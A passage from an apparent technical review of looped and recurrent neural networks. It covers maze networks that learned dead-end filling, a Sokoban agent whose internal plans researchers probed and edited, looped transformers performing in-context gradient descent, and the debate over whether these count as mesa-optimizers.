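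The training mazes had exactly one route between any two squares, and the start was always at a dead end. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested Bansal and colleagues' trained network and one from Anil and colleagues on mazes that varied both features.

The networks did as well as reported when only maze size changed. With 3,000 loops, Bansal and colleagues' network solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99×99. Anil and colleagues' network did nearly as well up to 59×59 but did worse on larger mazes.

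Next, Knutson and colleagues let the start have more than one open neighbour. Even on 9×9 mazes, this cut the accuracy of Bansal and colleagues' network from 100% to 72%, and of Anil and colleagues' to 94%. Extra loops did not help. The errors were often on the start square or next to it. Dead-end filling handles such mazes, so neither network had learned exactly that rule.

Opening some of the walls caused a different failure, because it created alternative routes. In the example maze, suppose that the two wall squares to the right of T and above I are open:

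```
#  D  #  #  #
#  C  #  #  #
S  A  B  T  K
#  #  E  #  J
#  G  F  H  I
```

Two routes now connect B and T, one of a single step and a detour of seven steps through E, F, H, I, J and K. Dead-end filling removes D, G and C and then stops, because every remaining square on the detour has two neighbours. It therefore marks both routes, although only the short one is correct.

Bansal and colleagues' network makes the same mistake. Its accuracy dropped quickly as more walls were opened, and running it beyond 30 loops made no difference. Knutson and colleagues compared its output with that of dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of different sizes, with and without alternative routes. The two outputs matched on 98.8% of the mazes, including some where both were wrong. This is strong evidence that the network uses dead-end filling, at least when the start is at a dead end, because a network using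 another method would be unlikely to make the same errors. The output of Anil and colleagues' network matched much less closely, and often resembled dead-end filling with pieces missing.

Knutson and colleagues suggest that this may be goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one. The researchers wanted the network to find the shortest route. In the training mazes, removing the dead ends always left the shortest route, so nothing in training distinguished the two goals.

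Knutson and colleagues retrained the network on more varied 9×9 mazes, in which each wall had a small chance of being open. A 1% chance was enough to greatly improve accuracy on mazes with alternative routes, but the retrained networks did worse on larger mazes. The researchers could not match the retrained networks' behaviour to any known algorithm.

They also found that Bansal and colleagues' network usually does not settle on a fixed point, contrary to the original paper's conclusion. After 3,000 loops on 59×59 mazes, its state alternated between two points in 98 of 100 cases, though the decoded answer was still correct. A rule that halts the network only when its state stops changing would therefore never halt it in those cases.

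### How reliably training finds a stable procedure

*NeuralSolver* (Esteves, Vasco and Melo, 2024) extends these networks to tasks whose output differs in size from the input. Overthinking can persist in networks with small latent states even when they are trained with the progressive loss, so *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (2024) limits how far the block can push two states apart.

*DART* (Tran, Phung and colleagues, 2026) again used the maze and chess tasks to test networks with recall. After standard training on 9×9 mazes, one run solved nearly every 31×31 maze and another solved fewer than half. With the progressive loss added, the average was 75%, well below the 97% that Bansal and colleagues reported for larger mazes. The reason is unclear, though Bansal and colleagues excluded networks that had trained poorly, which may have raised their figure.

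On chess, the standard network's accuracy was 81% after 30 loops but fell to 1% after 50, even though the network had recall. With the progressive loss, accuracy after 50 loops was 83%.

Tran and colleagues propose DART, which adds a second network, the critic, to training. The critic sees a puzzle together with an answer and learns to score correct answers, slightly blurred with noise, higher than the looped network's answers. The looped network trains both to match the correct answer and to raise its score from the critic. Accuracy on 31×31 mazes was 99.9% with DART and 98.2% with a much simpler change, training the network to be less than fully confident. On chess, DART raised peak accuracy to 85% but did not prevent overthinking. Accuracy fell to 11% after 50 loops unless the researchers also used the progressive loss.

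### Candidates without a comparison

The maze network learned an iterative algorithm that works on mazes thousands of times larger in area than those it trained on. The FAR AI post calls it "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points. That label seems too generous under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because the network's algorithm, dead-end filling, applies a local test to each square and doesn't represent whole routes or their lengths. Each training maze had only one route, so there were no alternatives to compare. When Knutson and colleagues gave the network mazes with two routes, it kept both.

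Some other networks are harder to classify. Knutson and colleagues trained a simpler equilibrium network that can pick a single route when there are several, though how it chooses is unknown. It does not always pick the shortest route. In one example it chose a valid route of length 11 when the shortest had length 8.

The chess networks come closest to showing competing candidates. In one example from Schwarzschild and colleagues, the output after 15 loops gave some weight to several rook moves and to a check by the queen. Over the following loops, the output settled first on the rook and then on its destination. The network could be searching through the consequences of each move, or it could equally be an amortized policy whose first guess becomes sharper with more loops. The output shows which squares have the most weight, but not whether the network computed the opponent's reply.

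Tran and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that the standard chess network evaluates its moves. In 85% of the puzzles they tracked, the network produced the correct move at some point but had lost it by the last loop. A process that scored candidate moves and kept the best would probably not do this. Training with the progressive loss makes the network keep its answer, but this doesn't show that it evaluates moves, because a stable state is enough to explain it. Tran and colleagues write that such networks lack explicit mechanisms for checking answers, exploring alternatives and backtracking, but this describes the architecture, and training could still produce such mechanisms in the weights. DART's critic does evaluate candidate answers, but it is a separate network used only in training.

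The FAR AI post came out of a search for examples of mesa-optimizers, but the maze network's range of goals seemed too narrow to be of much use. The work led to a recurrent network trained to play Sokoban, a game in which pushing a box the wrong way can make the puzzle unsolvable.

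## A recurrent agent that learned to plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player walks on a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square, but the player cannot pull boxes. A box in a corner therefore stays there, and a box in a corridor can block off everything beyond it. One wrong push can make a level unsolvable long before the player notices, so the player needs to work out the consequences of a push before making it.

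### An agent with no planner built in

Programs for such games usually plan with an explicit model, which predicts the result of each move, and an explicit search procedure, which tries out sequences of moves in the model. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, built an agent with neither. It learned by model-free reinforcement learning, in which the agent plays many levels and training makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. The agent received 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It lost 1 for taking a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

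The agent's network has three convolutional layers with distinct weights and runs all three in sequence three times before each move, so its effective depth is nine, not counting the layers that encode the board and choose the move. Each layer has a memory of 32 numbers for every square of the board, and learned gates control what the memory keeps and overwrites. Every layer also has input injection. The agent keeps its latent state from one move to the next, so the loops for a new move start where the last ones stopped.

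Guez and colleagues trained the agent on 900,000 computer-generated levels, each with four boxes in an 8×8 playing area. After a billion steps of play, it solved 99% of new levels, while a deep network without recurrence solved 96%. Three networks designed to imitate a planning method solved 84%, 57% and 56%.

The researchers also collected harder levels by keeping those that a trained agent failed ten times. Their best agents solved 95% of the medium set and 80% of the hard set. Looping within a move was not essential to these results. After a billion steps of training on medium levels, an agent with nine distinct layers, run once per move, solved 94% of them, compared with 91.5% for an agent with three layers run three times. The nine-layer agent was also the one that solved 80% of the hard levels. A conventional tree search guided by a smaller network solved 94% of the hard levels, but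 it took ten hours, while the nine-layer agent took less than 48 minutes.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planning agent to handle new situations, learn from relatively little data and do better with more time to compute. To test whether extra time helped, they made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so the network kept looping while the board stayed the same. The agents then solved about 5% more of the medium levels. A recurrent network without convolutions did not improve with the extra steps.

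### Reading the plan from the latent state

These results do not show what happens during the extra loops. Bush and colleagues trained their own copy of the agent and looked for a plan in its latent state. They guessed that the network would store a plan square by square, and trained probes to answer two questions about each square:

- From which direction will the agent next step onto it?
- In which direction will the agent next push a box off it?

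The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. The correct answer depended on what the agent did later, so the researchers could record it only after the level ended.

Each probe was a linear classifier with 160 parameters that read only the 32 numbers one layer held for the square in question. Control probes of the same kind, trained on the picture of the board instead of the latent state, did far worse. Adding the eight surrounding squares to the input barely helped the latent-state probes but helped the controls a great deal, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

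Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions on the board as arrows, which mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When they held the agent still for five steps, giving it 15 extra loops, the decoded plan came to match the agent's later moves more closely.

The agent also changed its plan when a route would not work. In one level, the first loop produced a short route that pushed a box down into a corridor. The box would have blocked the corridor, and the agent could not have got behind it to push it onwards or reached another box beyond it. Over the next few loops, the agent replaced this route with a longer one that avoided the corridor.

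In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained another copy of the agent for two billion steps and tested similar probes on the hard levels. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 100% when there are no missed or false predictions and falls with either kind of error. The probe for box directions scored 86%, and the probe for the agent's direction 72%. The box probe could predict more than 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

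### Rewriting the plan

To test whether the agent uses this plan, Bush and colleagues edited it and watched what the agent did. A trained probe has one vector w for each answer, such as "right" or "never". Adding that vector to the state g at a square pushes the state towards that answer:

g′ = g + w

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the trained probes' vector for "never" at squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the first square of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The control edits used vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

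| Layer edited | Agent's path | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The controls' results varied widely between random probes, but the trained vectors worked much more often at every layer. After a successful edit, the decoded plan for the rest of the board also changed to fit the longer route.

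These levels were simple and hand-made, but in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues tried a more precise edit at individual steps of hard levels. Editing the planned direction of a box changed its movement as intended 49% of the time, and many failures came from edits that would have trapped the box. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate was 82.5%. Editing the agent's own planned direction succeeded only 7% of the time, or 21% if any of the three alternatives counted, so the agent's path seems to follow mostly from the plan for the boxes.

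When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed that instead. The maze networks with input injection similarly recovered from damage to their state. Bush and colleagues had avoided this by repeating the "never" edits at every step.

### Moving in circles to gain time

The agent runs three loops per move and has no halting rule. It sometimes walks in a circle and returns to where it started without touching a box, which lowers its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of which began within the first five steps. They proposed that training had favoured the cycles because each extra step gives the network three more loops to improve its plan before it makes a push it cannot undo.

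If so, the agent should circle when its plan is poor. On hard levels, the box probe's F1 score was 51% at the start of a cycle and 68% at the same point in levels where the agent was not circling. The score also rose faster during cycles, by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60.

Giving the agent time another way should make the circles unnecessary. When the researchers held it still for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. They also held it still when it was about to circle, for as many steps as the circle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then spent at least 30 steps following the same path it would have taken after the circle.

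Finally, they trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often the agents did it, while the total number of steps spent standing still or circling stayed about the same. Some circling continued, so a small share of the circling may be accidental.

The agent therefore learned to vary how much computation it used without the halting unit and ponder cost that Graves had needed. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle scored only 31%, compared with 13% for always answering yes, so the agent may not represent circling as a way to gain time.

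The extra thinking time mainly prevents greedy moves. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at levels that the agent solved with six steps of thinking but failed without them. In the failed attempts, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early. Six thinking steps raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7%. Accuracy fell slightly beyond 16 steps, a mild form of overthinking.

### The circuit that extends plans

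Probes show what the plan is, but not how the network builds it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the mechanism in the weights of the 2024 network by examining its channels. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers per square. A channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole board, so it forms a small map. The three layers have 96 channels in total.

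The researchers found that 59 of these maps hold the plan. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means a box there will move right. The plan can therefore be read from single channels without training a probe. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can store two different pushes that start from the same square at different times.

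To check these labels, the researchers erased the channels' memory before each step, so the network had to recompute them from the current board. Erasing the 59 plan channels cut the solve rate by 58%, and erasing the other 37 cut it by 11%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels still cut the rate by 41%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

The network builds a plan by the following steps, which overlap in time:

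1. Weights that respond to the picture of the board place short pieces of route next to boxes and targets.
2. Other weights extend each piece by one square per layer, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. The weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop the extension.
4. Where two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

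In this idealized example of the first two steps, a box is on square 1 of an open row and the target is on square 7. The table shows the "box right" channel, with an arrow on each square where the plan is to push the box right.

| Extensions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | → | | | | | → |
| 1 | → | → | | | → | → |
| 2 | → | → | → | → | → | → |

The two pieces meet after two extensions. A plan that grew only from the box would need five.

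The weights that extend a route can also erase it. In one 20×20 level, a route segment growing backwards from the target reached a junction where it could continue up or turn left. It went up because the weights for going straight are stronger. It then turned at a wall and ran into another wall. The negative value at that second wall spread back along the route and weakened the upward branch. The left branch then became active, grew, and met the route coming from the box.

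To test this explanation, Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values at the last wall to be positive. The backtracking stopped, and the network's plan ran straight through the wall. They repeated the test in 512 levels at moments when part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative value. Making that value positive kept the plan from fading in 85% of cases in the long-term channels and 49% in the short-term ones. Negative values in the short-term channels also have other uses, including the competition between directions.

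### What plays the part of evaluation

The Sokoban agent clearly provides three of the four kinds of evidence for internal search: extra loops help, probes with controls can read the plan, and editing the plan changes the moves. Evidence for the fourth, that harder levels need more loops, is mixed. Levels the agent solves only after more thinking steps tend to have longer solutions, but the number of thinking steps has little relation to how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, must examine.

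The evidence that the network evaluates its candidates is less direct. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent did not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. They found no sign that it represented two plans at the same time, and no probe that read a separate value for each plan.

The 2025 paper found rival plans in the agent and a mechanism for choosing between them. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers removed the weights through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active, as they do in the maze network that fills in dead ends.

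Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the strength of a route's activation works somewhat like an estimate of its value. Targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the agent selects the route with the strongest activation. However, the strength does not measure a route's length, even though training penalized each step by 0.1 points and so made shorter routes worth more. The agent still usually selects short routes because they connect first.

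The researchers confirmed this by starting the network with two partly drawn routes in its state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network kept the longer route, but when they left three squares to fill on the longer route and two on the shorter one, it kept the shorter one.

On this evidence, "planning" is a fair description. The network forms routes several moves ahead, drops those that run into obstacles, chooses between competing routes and acts on the result. It also predicts consequences, although these predictions are crude and consist mainly of which square a push leads to and whether something is in the way.

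Whether the network is also a mesa-optimizer is more debatable. Taufeeque and colleagues say their work settles that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. The Sokoban network comes much closer than the maze network to meeting Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective. It represents the targets explicitly, and its choice between routes depends on them. But activation strength both encodes the plan and serves as its score, and it also reflects how the route was built and a built-in bias towards some directions. The circuit has no separate measure of how good a plan is. If a score spread across the plan is enough, the network can reasonably be called a mesa-optimizer, with an objective that differs harmlessly from the training reward.

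### A plan that people could read

Researchers found the network's plan in its latent state, read it many moves ahead and changed it, even though the network never outputs the plan. Recurrence alone therefore does not make a plan unreadable. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks and found similar plan channels and extension weights in all of them, and competition between directions in most, so the finding does not depend on a single training run.

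Several features made the plan unusually easy to find. The network has only 1.29 million parameters. Its state is laid out like the board, so researchers knew where to look for the plan for each square. They also knew what a Sokoban plan consists of, and could check each probe against the agent's later moves. A language model's latent state has no such board-like layout, and its plans could concern almost anything. Bush and colleagues found preliminary evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

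The experiments also do not show that looping caused the planning. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network without recurrence, and a probe predicted its future box moves with an F1 score of 84.5%. The network formed its plan over the early and middle layers. It had to compute the plan from scratch at every step, so the plan did not improve during the level, unlike the recurrent agent's. This network solved 59% of medium levels, compared with 77% for the recurrent agent. Other researchers have found look-ahead in a chess network without loops.

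With a simpler decoder that works on boards of any size, the agent solved zigzag levels of up to 15×15 squares but failed on all larger ones, however much computation it was given. The 2025 analysis found that it failed because the activations fade as a route gets longer. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the state by 1.2 raised the limit to 25×25, but larger factors could make the activations chaotic and leave the plan stuck in a loop.

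The mechanism is not fully understood, even in this small network. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they do not know how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another. Moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan it chooses, for no reason they could identify.

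## Looped transformers that run gradient descent on their input

Researchers had to infer the Sokoban agent's objective from its circuits. For networks trained on regression, they can write a candidate objective and algorithm as equations and compare both with the trained weights.

The task is a simple form of in-context learning, in which a model learns from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Each prompt contains pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) that follow one hidden rule, followed by a new x whose y the network must predict. In the simplest version, the rule is y = w·x. Training draws a new w for every prompt, so the network can't rely on a memorized w and has to work it out from the pairs during the forward pass.

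### Gradient descent by hand

Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for y at x = 3. Gradient descent starts with a guess for w and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the error. The squared error, with the usual factor of one half, is

L(w) = ½(w − 2)² + ½(2w − 4)²

Its slope is (w − 2) + 2(2w − 4) = 5w − 10. With a step size of 0.1, each step is

w → w − 0.1 × (5w − 10) = 0.5w + 1

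Starting from w = 0, the estimates are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. Each step halves the distance to the correct value of 2, which is a fixed point of the update. A step size of 0.2 would reach 2 in one step, and a step size above 0.4 would overshoot by more each time.

### One attention layer as one step

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed that a single attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent. They used linear attention, which omits the softmax, the function that normally turns match scores into positive weights adding up to 1. Each position j computes a query, and each example i computes a key and a value. Position j then multiplies each value by the match between its key and the query, and adds up the results.

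The construction changes the data instead of w. At each example, the state stores x and a remainder r, the part of y that the current w does not explain. At the start w is 0, so r equals y. If the key is xᵢ, the query is xⱼ and the value is −0.1 × rᵢ, the layer computes

rⱼ → rⱼ − 0.1 × (Σ rᵢxᵢ) × xⱼ

The factor 0.1 × Σ rᵢxᵢ equals the change gradient descent would make to w. On the first loop it is 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1. The position with the new x starts at r = 0 and does not contribute to the sum. Its r ends up as the negative of the prediction, and the decoder flips the sign.

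| After loop | r at x = 1 | r at x = 2 | r at x = 3 | Implied w | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −5.25 | 1.75 | 5.25 |

Looping the layer repeats the gradient descent step with the same weights, and the prediction approaches 6. The network never stores w itself. It needs no input injection, because the state keeps every x and the still unexplained part of each y.

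*Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) proves that when looped linear transformers run gradient descent on their input, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of loops. The rate depends on how evenly the examples cover the different directions of the input.

### A looped transformer that executes programs

Looped transformers with hand-set weights can do much more than regression. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) designed a looped transformer that works like a processor. Its input sequence contains a program, a memory and a scratchpad for intermediate results, and each loop executes one instruction and writes the result back into the sequence.

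Their simplest machine has a single instruction, SUBLEQ, which takes three addresses, A, B and C. It subtracts the number at A from the number at B, stores the result at B, and jumps to the instruction at C if the result is zero or less. If A holds 3 and B holds 5, the first execution leaves 2 at B and the program continues with the next instruction. A second execution leaves −1 at B and the program jumps to C. This instruction is enough for a general-purpose computer, and the transformer that runs it has nine layers.

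With 13 layers, similar designs can approximately invert a matrix or train a small neural network on data in the prompt. A longer program needs more loops but no more layers. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) proves a similar result for a looped 23-layer network without attention.

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Giannou and colleagues caution that their way of choosing weights has nothing in common with how developers train language models.

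### What trained networks learned

In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues also trained a single linear attention layer on prompts of ten examples, with ten numbers in each input. Its predictions almost exactly matched those of one step of gradient descent with the best step size. Different algorithms can make the same predictions, so the researchers also compared the weights. After a simple rescaling, they averaged the trained weights with the hand-designed ones, and the resulting layer had the same error as either. They also ran the trained layer repeatedly, although they had trained it to run only once. With slightly smaller steps, its error fell just as it does under repeated gradient descent.

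A layer trained to run twice did better than two steps of plain gradient descent. It matched a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step, a form of preconditioning. When the input has several numbers, the error can be steep in some directions and shallow in others, and a step size small enough for the steep directions makes slow progress in the shallow ones. The transformation is meant to even out this difference. Five layers with distinct weights also behaved like GD++, but only if each GD++ step had its own step size and transformation.

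In *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (2023), Yang, Lee and colleagues tested a more realistic architecture with softmax attention and feed-forward parts. They trained a standard 12-layer transformer with 9.48 million parameters and a looped one-layer transformer with 0.79 million. With 20-number inputs and 40 examples, the looped model matched the standard one and came close to the best possible fit. However, it was trained for 20 loops, and it did worse with 12, which gives it the same effective depth as the standard model.

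Without input injection, the looped model's error grew quickly when the model ran for more loops than in training. The model settled on a stable answer when it used input injection and was trained with a loss that scored its answers after each of the last 15 loops.

Yang and colleagues then trained probes to read two quantities from the latent state: the sum of xᵢyᵢ, which determines the first gradient step, and the best-fitting w. In the looped model, both became easier to read with every loop. In the standard model, they were easiest to read around the tenth layer and harder afterwards. The looped model's pattern is consistent with an iterative method but doesn't show which one.

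The looped model also did worse than the standard one on inputs three times as large as those in training. Gradient descent with a fixed step size fails in the same way, so this result does not rule it out. If the worked example used the pairs (3, 6) and (6, 12), a step size of 0.1 would take w from 0 to 9 and then to −22.5. A task in which only three of the 20 numbers in w were non-zero is more informative. With 40 examples, the squared error was 0.0006 for the looped model and 0.0017 for the standard one, while solving the equations directly left an error of about 10⁻¹³. Yang and colleagues conclude that their model imitates an algorithm on the kind of data it was trained on, and has not learned one that works on all data.

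### What researchers have proved about training

A proof that training produces a particular algorithm has to show that gradient descent on the network's weights leads to that algorithm. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) gave a partial result, proving that for a single layer, the weights with the lowest training loss carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to one linear attention layer looped L times.

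Each loop of their model changes the implied w by

w → w − (1/n) × A × gradient

where n is the number of examples and A is a learned matrix, the preconditioner. For a single input number, A is just a number a. If σ is the average of x² in the prompt, L loops leave a fraction (1 − aσ)ᴸ of the original error in w. In the worked example σ is 2.5 and a is 0.2, so each loop leaves half. Setting a to 1/σ would remove the error in one loop, but σ varies from prompt to prompt and a is fixed after training. The best a is therefore close to 1/σ for a typical prompt.

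Gatmiry and colleagues prove the corresponding result for many input numbers. The best A is close to the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how the inputs vary, individually and together, across the training distribution. With that A, the model runs exactly L steps of preconditioned gradient descent.

They also prove that training gets close to this optimum when the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. This is not obvious, because the training loss is not a simple bowl with one low point. Writing ℓ for the training loss, they show that as long as ℓ is not already small,

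(size of the gradient of ℓ)² ≥ (1/16) × ℓ^((2L − 1)/L)

The slope therefore can't vanish while the loss is high, and training can't get stuck at a bad solution.

The proof fixes most of the attention weights in advance, in the pattern needed for gradient descent. In the convergence result, only A can change, and every possible A gives some form of preconditioned gradient descent. Training can therefore find a good preconditioner, but it can't choose between gradient descent and other algorithms. The review *Context Collapse* (2026) states that the learned block "necessarily" carries out L iterations of gradient descent, but this is true only when the weights are restricted in this way.

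The other limit is the number of examples. For ten-number inputs and two loops, the theorem about the best A requires about 655 million examples per prompt, and each further loop raises that number more than 16-fold. Far fewer were enough in experiments with five-number inputs, where A came close to the predicted matrix even when the prompt had fewer than five examples. Models trained with two or five loops also kept improving when Gatmiry and colleagues ran them for more loops, including on inputs with a different covariance.

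*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) points out that the 2024 error bound for many loops was no better than what one gradient step achieves, so it did not establish any benefit from looping. The 2025 paper proves that with two or more loops, the best looped model has a strictly lower loss than the same layer run once, and that the number of loops needed for a very small loss grows only with the logarithm of the input's size.

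Work in 2026 extended these results to other tasks. *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) studies models trained to find the direction in which the data vary most. Training converges to the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the covariance matrix and rescales it, with one multiplication per loop. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) trained looped models from scratch to find the rule behind yes-or-no labels. Models with 20 loops had a lower error than those with five or ten, and their weights developed the structure described in the paper's theory. This result comes from an experiment rather than a proof, and the models were shown the correct rule during training, not just its answers.

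### The claim of mesa-optimization

In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues called their trained transformers mesa-optimizers, but they had trained those networks directly on regression problems, so learning from examples was the task itself. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained transformers only to predict the next element of a sequence, as language models do.

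Each element was a vector of numbers, which a matrix W turned into the next element, with some noise. Every sequence had a new random W. The researchers' hypothesis was that the network fits its own matrix Φ to the sequence so far by reducing

Lₜ(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖next element − Φ × current element‖²

and then uses Φ to predict what comes next.

The researchers propose that the first layer copies each element into the next position, which turns the sequence into input–output pairs, and that later layers fit those pairs. A probe could read the previous element from the first layer's output almost perfectly. In their version for deep networks, most layers compute a preconditioner, and a single gradient step at the end uses it.

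The trained network with one linear attention layer carried out one step of gradient descent almost exactly. The researchers could reproduce the behaviour of the six-layer network using 16 numbers per attention head in each layer instead of 3,200. Over the course of a sequence, the predictions of standard transformers with three and seven layers improved almost exactly as those of the proposed algorithm did with three and seven steps. The match is more convincing because the researchers had tuned the algorithm to predict well rather than to imitate the transformers.

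The standard transformers in these comparisons had distinct layers, so this kind of internal optimization doesn't require looping.

### Other algorithms that fit as well

Matching error curves is weak evidence for a particular algorithm. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that standard transformers resemble an iterative form of Newton's method more than gradient descent. In the worked example, the exact answer is Σxy / Σx² = 10/5. Newton's method improves an estimate m of 1/5 by the rule m → 2m − 5m², and then w = 10m. Starting from m = 0.1 gives the same first two estimates as gradient descent:

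| Estimate of w | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 4th | 1.875 | 1.992 |

Fu and colleagues found that each middle layer made about as much progress as three steps of Newton's method. The transformers also worked on data whose error surface is very steep in some directions and shallow in others, where gradient descent is slow. This is evidence against the transformers running plain gradient descent, but weaker evidence against the 2023 account, in which most layers also approximate an inverse. Newton's method and gradient descent minimize the same squared error, so the dispute is over which optimizer the network runs.

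*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) found that a small trained transformer was about as accurate as four steps of gradient descent. The transformer seemed too small to carry out four steps by the known construction, so it may have been using some other method with similar accuracy.

Statistical accounts of in-context learning describe the network as inferring the most probable rule from the examples. On these tasks, that inference leads to the same predictions as gradient descent, and von Oswald and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that their algorithm can be described in those terms. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) lists several such accounts but leaves open whether each loop performs one more internal update.

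It is even less clear that any of this applies to large language models. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that real models learn from ordinary text, not from prompts full of regression problems. The hand-designed weights are also unrealistic, because in a model the size of Meta's LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the matrices would have to be zero. LLaMA-7B's actual matrices have far fewer values near zero.

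Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning in LLaMA-7B with gradient descent on the model's own weights, using the same examples. Gradient descent that averages over all the examples gives the same result in any order, but the model's in-context answers depended on the order. The two methods also changed the model's outputs in different ways. These tests are strong evidence against the claim that in-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning the model. They provide less evidence about whether a language model fits a much smaller model inside its latent state, as the regression experiments suggest.

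### An objective about the prompt

The objective in these networks is to fit the examples in each new prompt. A network that predicts house prices from floor area would look for the value of w that best fits the listed houses. Its objective favours neither high nor low prices, and it would fit false prices just as readily. By contrast, in the example adapted from Hubinger and colleagues, the agent that plans routes to red doors has an objective about where it ends up, and it acts to get there.

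The regression network is a borderline mesa-optimizer, even in the narrow sense. Its state contains the error on each example, but it doesn't have to compute the total squared error. The objective is implicit in the attention weights that turn those errors into a step. The network also improves one estimate instead of comparing several, so it is clearly doing iterative internal optimization but less clearly doing search.

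A transformer's learned objective can still be wrong for a new task. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues gave their sequence-trained transformers regression prompts of the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. The first layer paired every element with the next one, as it had learned to do, so it correctly paired x₁ with y₁ but also paired y₁ with the unrelated x₂. The later layers fitted these false pairs along with the real ones, and the error rose briefly before it fell. Adding a separator after each pair, and training only that separator's vector, made the predictions considerably more accurate.

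## Small recursive models for Sudoku, mazes and ARC puzzles

Researchers could list in advance the algorithms a looped network might learn for regression, but they have no such list for hard Sudokus, where people and programs often have to try a digit, run into a contradiction and go back. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small looped network, HRM, on 1,000 of these puzzles, and it solved 55% of new ones. The language models they tested, such as DeepSeek R1, solved none. HRM drew wide attention, and several groups have since investigated whether it searches for its answers.

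### Two modules at different speeds

HRM consists of two modules, each a four-layer transformer with its own latent state. The low-level module updates its state z_L several times while the high-level state z_H stays fixed. The high-level module then updates z_H once, using the result:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x), repeated T times
z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), once

HRM repeats this cycle N times and decodes its answer from z_H alone. Wang and colleagues took the idea of two speeds from the brain, but they also wanted to fix a practical problem. The state of an ordinary recurrent network tends to settle too early, and further loops then do nothing. In HRM, each new z_H gives the low-level module a new state to settle toward.

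In the published experiments, T and N were both 2, so each round consists of six calls, or 24 layers. The model runs up to 16 rounds, for a maximum effective depth of 384 layers.

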